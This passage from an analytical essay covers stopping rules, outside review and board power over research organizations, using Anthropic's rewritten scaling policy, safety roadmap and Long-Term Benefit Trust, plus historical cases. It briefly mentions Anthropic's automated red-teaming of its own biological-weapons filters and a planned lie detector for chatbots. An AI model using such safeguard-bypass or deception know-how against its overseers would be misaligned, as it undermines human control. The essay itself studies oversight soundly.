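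The promise to shut down ineffective programmes was a loose stopping rule, with no threshold or deadline. After the first bad result, Evidence Action gave the programme another year, which was reasonable because one possible cause of the failure could be fixed. But an organization less willing to stop could have used the same promise to ask for a third trial and then a fourth.

### How often a rule stops the wrong project

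A deadline prevents this, but a strict one can also end good work. Suppose a rule stops any approach after three years without a success. If an approach can work and has a 40% chance of succeeding each year, the rule wrongly stops it 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If its yearly chance is 10%, the rule wrongly stops it 73% of the time. These percentages measure how often the rule makes a mistake, whereas the earlier Bayesian example covered what a funder should believe after such a run.

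The last column of the table covers approaches that cannot work but have a 5% chance each year of producing a result that looks like a success, which would keep the rule from ending them.

| Years allowed without success | Workable, 40% yearly chance: wrongly stopped | Workable, 10% yearly chance: wrongly stopped | Unworkable: rightly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 77% |
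| 10 | Under 1% | 35% | 60% |

Waiting longer protects long shots, but slowly. The error for the 10% approach would take about fifteen years to fall to 22%, the level the faster approach reaches after three. Meanwhile, unworkable approaches use up money and get more chances to produce a false success. If every funder in a field adopted the three-year rule, nearly three-quarters of the workable long shots would be cut, while most of the workable quick projects would survive. The field would then look more productive because the remaining projects would be those that produce results early.

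Long-shot research therefore needs a stopping rule based on a result that should come sooner than success. For example, a sound method might have only a 10% chance each year of solving the whole problem, but an 80% chance of passing a smaller test, such as beating a simple method on a new chatbot. An unsound method might pass that test 30% of the time. If the team runs the test on three chatbots and stops unless the method passes at least two, it will wrongly stop a sound method about 10% of the time, compared with 73% under the three-year rule, and still stop an unsound one 78% of the time.

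These figures assume that passing the small test depends on whether the method is sound, which may be the hardest part to establish. If passing doesn't depend on that, the test is only another stand-in for the team's goal. When nobody can think of an informative early test, a better rule is to make the team argue its case again after three years, without ending the work automatically.

### Anthropic's roadmap and its rewritten policy

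AI companies have published such rules about their own products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, contained something close to a stopping rule for the company. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that description.

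In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the versions by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company dropped the implied promise to pause and turned some of its own commitments, such as protecting models from theft by the most capable governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and made a few smaller promises that do not depend on what competitors do.

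The company mainly argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave the people assessing a model a reason not to declare that it had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Stopping rules with severe consequences generally have this weakness, because evidence looks more ambiguous to the person making a decision when they have more to lose from it.

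Anthropic's revised policy requires the company to publish a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) gives each goal a target date and logs every change. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the old wording of goals that the company has completed, altered or retired.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
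| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two; postponed part of one from May to September, then judged both broadly successful |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted a framework as fulfilling this on 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training matches its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts done less extensively than planned |
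| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

The goal about getting around safeguards had a fairly clear test. Anthropic had to do better than the people who earn rewards for finding flaws in its filters against biological weapons. In October it reported that its automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of reaching this goal, but highly confident of finishing the report on data. Outsiders can check such statements against the results, but they would need many more goals to judge whether Anthropic's confidence is reliable.

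The archive also shows that Anthropic made some goals easier. One security project was meant to cover physical security as well as isolated computer networks. Anthropic left out most of the physical part in favour of other work, and still said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. In July it "clarified" a promise to update Claude's published principles within 90 days of internal changes, so that the 90 days now start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed principles.

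The goal on Claude's training is the most instructive. Anthropic used an automated process to check a sample of training data for conflicts with Claude's principles. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Dropping a check that adds nothing is sensible, as long as the check could have found a problem if there was one. After Anthropic retired this goal, its roadmap had five dated goals, none of them under alignment. It still promised to keep the published principles up to date, and said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful.

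These roadmap goals are for building things, and none commits Anthropic to end a line of safety research if the results are disappointing. The roadmap is therefore a better example of keeping a public record of promises than of planning when to stop research.

### If the author can rewrite the rule

An organization that writes its own rule can change it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has issued at least eight versions of its policy in under three years. In October 2024, it admitted in its history of the policy that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late. The new version extended the limit between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the old limit encouraged rushed testing. That may well be true, but an organization that misses a deadline can usually find a reason why the deadline was too strict. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security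 standard to exclude some attacks by insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

From its second version, the old policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without similar safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

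But a rule that its author can change is still useful if outsiders can see the change. Because the earlier versions remained public, Williams and Freund could compare them with the new one and list what Anthropic had given up. Employees, customers and legislators learned that the company did not expect to pause alone, which they needed to know. If Anthropic had made only private plans, it could have abandoned them without anyone noticing. Anthropic also credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on safeguards it still uses.

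Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the company is "grading its own homework" and that others will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Both the benefit and the worry depend on whether anyone reads the changes and can respond to them. Publishing the changes leaves the decision with Anthropic, so it constrains the company less than a board or an outside evaluator with real authority could.

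In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though no rule required it to. By then it had dropped its promise to pause and had said only that it remained free to pause. Even with a binding rule, the company might not have held back.

### A usable rule for a research nonprofit

A nonprofit can write a more modest rule than Anthropic's, because it loses much less by ending one project than a company loses by pausing. The table gives an example for a laboratory trying to detect a chatbot's lies from its internal activity.

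| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The detector will beat a simple method on at least two of the next three major chatbots |
| Error rate | If the detector is sound, it will fail this test about 10% of the time |
| Date | Eighteen months after the grant begins |
| Judge | A named researcher who is not on the team and does not use the method |
| Default | The remaining money moves to other work unless the board votes to continue and publishes its reasons |
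| Second attempt | One, if the team can identify what went wrong and predict what will change when it is fixed |
| Staff | Six months' pay and first choice of places on other projects |
| Changes to the rule | Only before the results arrive, with the old wording and the reason left in public |

Stating the test's error rate in advance reminds the board that a failed test is not proof, and it stops the team from deciding afterwards that the test was always too hard. Allowing a second attempt keeps the board from dropping a good idea because the team executed it badly. Allowing only one retry, and asking for a prediction, keeps the team from offering a new excuse after each failure, as Lakatos complained that degenerating programmes do.

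The promise to staff will probably be the easiest part to leave out, because it costs money. For a team of eight who each cost $200,000 a year, six months' pay comes to $800,000. The laboratory should set that aside at the start, since it may not be able to raise it after a failure. It also needs the funder's written agreement that the rest of the grant can go to other work, because otherwise the team can save its jobs only by continuing the project.

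To decide whether the organization itself should continue, rather than a single project, the board could commit to comparing, perhaps every five years, another five years of work with closing and giving the money to two or three named alternatives. It should publish the comparison; MIRI's donors never saw one when the institute changed its goal. A laboratory with only one method needs this review most, because it has no other project to absorb its staff. It could arrange in advance for a larger institute to hire some of its researchers, so that they know where they might work next before they judge their own results.

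## Outside reviewers and boards with the power to stop work

A stopping rule needs someone to judge whether it has been met, and what that person can do depends on their role. An adviser gives an opinion of the organization's work. An auditor checks a claim against a standard and either certifies it or refuses to. Someone with authority decides what happens to the money and the staff. If a laboratory reports that its lie detector works on new chatbots, an adviser can tell the director that it doesn't and an auditor can refuse to certify the report, but the work continues until someone with authority ends it.

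### The Eugenics Record Office

The zoologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910. Its staff collected family records of human traits and promoted eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office day to day, campaigned for immigration limits and compulsory sterilization. In 1924 Congress passed an immigration law that effectively barred Eastern Europeans, Jews, Arabs and East Asians, and American authorities sterilized thousands of people they considered unfit, as The New York Times' *When racism was a science* recounts.

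Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, first paid for the office, then gave it to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body that ran it from 1918. In 1935 Carnegie brought in a panel of outside scientists led by the archaeologist Alfred Kidder. The panel found the records useless for studying human heredity, partly because they covered traits such as loyalty and a sense of humour, which a visiting field worker could hardly judge. Carnegie Science's *Statement on Eugenics Research* says the panel concluded that the research lacked scientific merit.

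The office stayed open for four more years. The panel could only advise, and Carnegie's president and trustees, who controlled the budget, had no deadline to respond. They also had little financial reason to hurry. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*, Harriman's gift had come with a $500,000 endowment, so no outside funder had to approve the work each year. The office was also cheap to run. *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)* puts its net cost at $316,472.69 over 351 months, or about $900 a month. Laughlin stayed in his post, and in 1936 he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg in Nazi Germany.

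New leaders probably made closure easier. Davenport had retired in 1934, the year before the panel met. Vannevar Bush became Carnegie's president in January 1939 and pushed Laughlin into retirement, and the office closed that December. Similarly, the California banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had left. But by 1939 the Nazis had made eugenics an embarrassment, so the panel's verdict may have mattered less than the change in public opinion. The review also came too late to prevent much of the harm. The records were flawed because of how the staff collected them, and a competent panel could have seen that in 1918.

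### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, had supported nuclear security work since the 1980s. In 2015 it began concentrating its money on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review, as Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* explains. The nuclear bet focused on the materials needed to make a nuclear bomb.

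MacArthur hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact in 2017. In *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the firm used data from May 2019 to June 2020 to examine, among other questions, whether outside conditions still allowed progress before the time limit ran out.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation's grantees had significantly helped to reduce nuclear risk. They had developed credible policies, contributed to small reductions in the production and storage of nuclear material, and helped to keep governments talking. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" from this work to the programme's much larger goal. Early in 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field, and it planned to end its nuclear grants in 2023.

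Defenders of the field objected that this verdict covered only one strategy. The United States' withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 was a serious setback that no grantee could have prevented. The evaluation included a warning not to treat it as an assessment of the wider field or of the grantees' efforts in general, but some people did. Critics also said the programme was ending at a terrible time, and Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the announcement. A later evaluation published by the MacArthur Foundation also described the programme as having ended "at a sensitive moment".

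The MacArthur Foundation tried to ease its exit from the nuclear field. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* describes a final round of about $30 million over three years, including flexible money for organizations that others in the field relied on. Many of those organizations made progress in stabilizing their finances. But MacArthur was winding down four programmes within a few years, and *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*, published by Inside Philanthropy, reports that grantees said the nuclear field faced the most acute problems because it had so little other support.

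The foundation's test may also have been too strict. If a programme costing $10 million a year lowered the annual chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten million people from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 1,000 lives a year on average, at $10,000 each. It would still show no line of sight to a world without nuclear danger. Nobody knows whether MacArthur's grants had an effect like this, but a review limited to the grand goal would miss it.

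Carnegie's office lasted four more years after reviewers found its science worthless, because the people who received the review had no plan to act on it. MacArthur had tied its review to a funding decision in advance, so within months it decided to leave, even though its evaluators had found useful work.

### What boards must do and what they tend to do

A nonprofit's board has the power to stop work, which most reviewers lack. American law requires directors to inform themselves and pay reasonable attention (the duty of care) and to put the organization's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Many lawyers add a duty of obedience to the organization's stated purpose.

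Courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed directors made honestly, and they can be lenient even when directors fall short. In 1974 a federal judge found that trustees of Sibley Hospital in Washington, D.C., had neglected their duties. They had left large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks with which some of them had ties. The judge let them stay on the board but required future trustees to read the court's opinion.

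Directors' legal duties do not require the work to succeed. Directors can read a failing laboratory's reports, ask sensible questions and vote in good faith to continue its work for three more years without breaking the law.

A new organization needs directors before it has a reputation, so founders often sit on the board themselves and invite people who already trust them. A funder may want a seat to oversee a large grant. In a technical field, these may also be the only people who understand the work. But a founder has usually chosen the method the board is judging, and a funder's representative may have recommended the grant to colleagues.

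Research on nonprofit boards gives only a rough idea of how much they help. In 2007 Francie Ostrower surveyed more than 5,000 American nonprofits and found that only a minority of boards were very active in monitoring programmes. Robert Herman and David Renz studied nonprofits around Kansas City and found that organizations with a reputation for effectiveness tended to have boards with the same reputation. That could mean that good boards improve organizations, that successful organizations attract good directors, or that people assume a respected organization has a good board.

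Studies of companies have a clearer measure of performance. Michael Weisbach found in 1988 that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. But in 2002 Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found no sign that large companies with more independent boards did better in the long run. Outsiders seem to make a board more responsive to bad news without necessarily improving the company. Those outsiders could see profits and a share price, while the directors of a safety laboratory see only what its managers choose to show them. The directors would need something like an agreed test, with results that reach them directly.

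Legal authority can also fail in practice, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman and staff and investors forced his return.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic in 2023, explains that only shareholders can normally elect, remove or sue a company's directors. That pushes directors to favour shareholders over members of the public, who may suffer if AI goes wrong but have no contract with the company. The trust is meant to correct this. It has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic (2026) says they hold no shares in the company.

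The trust's main power comes from a single special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, says this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven directors). Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the trust's other rights in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design the trust as outside lawyers, so they know the documents well but are hardly neutral.

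| What the trust can do | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Elect and remove four of the seven directors | A board committee can refer some of these choices to a vote of employees |
| Ask for information it reasonably needs | The company can withhold confidential customer information and refuse clearly unreasonable requests |
| Receive advance notice of some major actions | It gets notice, not a veto |
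| Choose its own new members | It must first consult the company's directors and chief executive |
| Advise the company's leaders | It has no authority over strategy or daily management |

The last limit comes from the share filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees heard that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid the release and would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen.

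The employee vote applies when the trust nominates a "designated" director or removes one without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's decision and let employees decide. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A founder therefore helps decide whether to challenge the trust, and the employees who would settle the dispute have much of their own wealth in the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

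The seven founders also jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and on the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share has gone, 85% of ordinary shareholders could vote to end the trust. The public has no say in this and cannot sue if the trustees neglect their purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust in court, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

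Up to late 2026, the trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and in April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had achieved this. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. His departure left the trust with three of the six sitting directors and, under the rules at the time, gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust had still not filled the seat in October. Choosing directors is the trust's most important power, and it went at least five months without using it to restore its own majority.

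By October 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained of the original five trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one later trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it, though this does not show that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The four serving in October had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees from outside the field may be more independent of it, but they would need technical advice to tell whether a safety method had failed.

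Law professor Kevin Frazier, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also saw no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

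Neither arrangement deals with research that isn't working. Anthropic's trustees could ask whether its alignment methods work on new models, but they would have to know enough to ask. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 but did not say what result would count as failure.

### Attorneys general and cy pres

When a charity's board fails, American state attorneys general can sue the directors, seek to remove them or ask a court to dissolve the charity. They usually act when money has been misused. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit that campaigns for gun rights, alleging that executives had spent its money on themselves. A judge ruled out dissolution in 2022, although a jury later found that the group's former leader had misspent millions of dollars. A weak research record is even less likely to persuade a court to close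 an organization.

This restraint is sensible because an official who could close any charity for being ineffective could use that power against one that criticized the governor. Attorneys general are elected politicians in most states, and they have no special ability to judge interpretability research. They did influence OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but that concerned control of charitable assets, which is much closer to their usual work.

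Courts can also use the doctrine of *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible". If a charitable gift's purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose. In 1867, for example, a Massachusetts court considered a bequest for turning public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery after the donor's death, so the court redirected the money to help formerly enslaved people.

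The Buck Trust shows how little the doctrine does about ineffectiveness. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Their value rose from about $10 million to several hundred million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it thought it would do more good. California's attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 a court refused it. Marin still had charitable needs, so Buck's purpose could still be carried out, and the court would not change it merely because the money could do more elsewhere.

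Many states now also let a court redirect a gift when following its terms would be wasteful. This mainly helps when a gift provides far more money than its purpose can use. An AI safety nonprofit with a mission such as "reducing risks from advanced AI" is very unlikely to run out of work while AI keeps advancing. A court might redirect a gift restricted to a method the laboratory has abandoned, but it will not decide that the laboratory should have abandoned the method sooner.

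### Proposals for AI safety

The law leaves this decision to boards and funders, so reformers have to work through them. Each proposal in the table gives somebody new information, but the proposal helps only if that information reaches someone who can use it.

| Proposal | Who learns | Who can act | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation paid for by the funder | The funder, and others if it publishes the report | The funder, when the grant comes up for renewal | Staff, if the funder withdraws |
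| A reviewer paid to argue for closure | The board | The board | Managers, and sound projects if nobody defends them well |
| Published retrospectives | Other laboratories and funders | Funders and people planning similar work | Authors who admit mistakes |
| Protected dissent | A director outside management | The board | The dissenter, if colleagues find out |
| Support for staff and projects after closure | Nobody directly | Managers and boards, who can close with less harm | Whoever pays for it |

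Independent evaluation is the most useful of these when the funder controls most of the budget. MacArthur's experience suggests agreeing on the question first. Whether a detector beats a simple method on new chatbots is a question about the laboratory's work, but whether it will make AI safe by 2030 depends mostly on events outside the laboratory. The funder should also say beforehand which answers would affect the grant, as it would with staged payments, and should publish the report. The laboratory could be allowed to correct factual errors before publication and attach a reply, but not to remove conclusions it dislikes.

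A reviewer paid to argue for closure would help when nobody on a friendly board wants to make that case. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's unchallenged plan. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A board should therefore look for a reviewer who already doubts the organization's method, and pay them the same whatever the board decides.

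A board that hears a critic should also hear a defence, because a persuasive critic will get some good work closed. Suppose 5 of 20 laboratories are failing, and a critic persuades the boards of 60% of the failing laboratories and 10% of the sound ones to close them. On average, 3 failing laboratories and 1.5 sound ones would close, so a third of the closures would be mistakes.

Retrospectives are much cheaper, and they can help people with no connection to the original project. MIRI's private research did not help outsiders in this way. A useful retrospective would include the original predictions, the failed experiments and the cost, and an outsider should check it against records from the time. Retrospectives rarely stop the projects they describe, since people usually write them after the work is over. Funders could change that by requiring a retrospective halfway through a grant. They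 would also have to reward honesty, as GiveWell did after the bad result on No Lean Season.

Staff often know about a failure before any reviewer does. MIRI published Lisa Thiergart's objections to its new strategy, but many employees would expect to be punished for such candour. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticize it, after reports that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. A nonprofit could let any employee write to a named director outside management, and require the board to record its answer. Rules against dismissal would protect the employee's current job but would do little to help them find another in a small field where many people know each other. The director should therefore be able to investigate without revealing who complained.

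The last proposal is a common fund to reduce what people lose when work stops. If ten laboratories with annual budgets of $4 million each contributed 2%, the fund would collect $800,000 a year, enough to cover the six months' pay in the sample stopping rule for one team. It could also pay someone to preserve data and hand over any project worth continuing. Laboratories that stayed open would be paying for others' closures, so they might resist joining unless a major funder made it a condition of its grants. MacArthur's final grants did something similar for a whole field, though the recipients were trying to survive without MacArthur, not close.

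### Too few reviewers, and too much caution

Outside oversight needs competent reviewers, and AI safety has few. Many have worked with the people they would judge, or hope to. Christiano, for example, helped to oversee Anthropic as one of its first trustees and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports. When several organizations use the same experts, their reviews can all reflect the same opinion.

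Evidence from other fields suggests that connected reviewers can still be useful. Danielle Li studied grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, but could also judge the quality of that work better. Their knowledge improved funding decisions at least as much as their bias worsened them. The NIH has thousands of potential reviewers, though, so it can keep close collaborators from reviewing each other more easily than the AI safety field can.

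A funder can partly overcome the shortage of qualified reviewers by asking narrower questions. Someone who has never worked on AI safety can check whether a team compared its method with a simple alternative, left out failed runs or tested on new data. The Carnegie panel's chairman, an archaeologist, could see that the records were poor without being an expert in eugenics. Likewise, Redwood's anonymous critics thought specialists in adversarial attacks could have warned it about its first project. An outsider is less able to judge whether a method that fails today might work in five years.

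Review can punish unusual ideas when it makes that harder judgement. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers each score the same 15 research proposals, and the reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Unlike the reviewers in Li's study, they were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so it's difficult to predict whether a specialist will be harsher or more generous. Some of the low scores for novel proposals may be deserved, because many new ideas are bad. But a field that closed every project with a low average score would mostly keep ideas that reviewers already understood.

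Averages also hide disagreement. A project that five reviewers each score 4 out of 10 has the same average as one that scores 10, 7, 1, 1 and 1. A funder looking for long shots might close the first and give the second another year if its supporters can name a result they expect by then. The funder could also reserve a tenth of its budget for work that reviewers dislike. Someone should still check whether those projects measure their results honestly, since a team can pursue a strange idea and still report its failures accurately.
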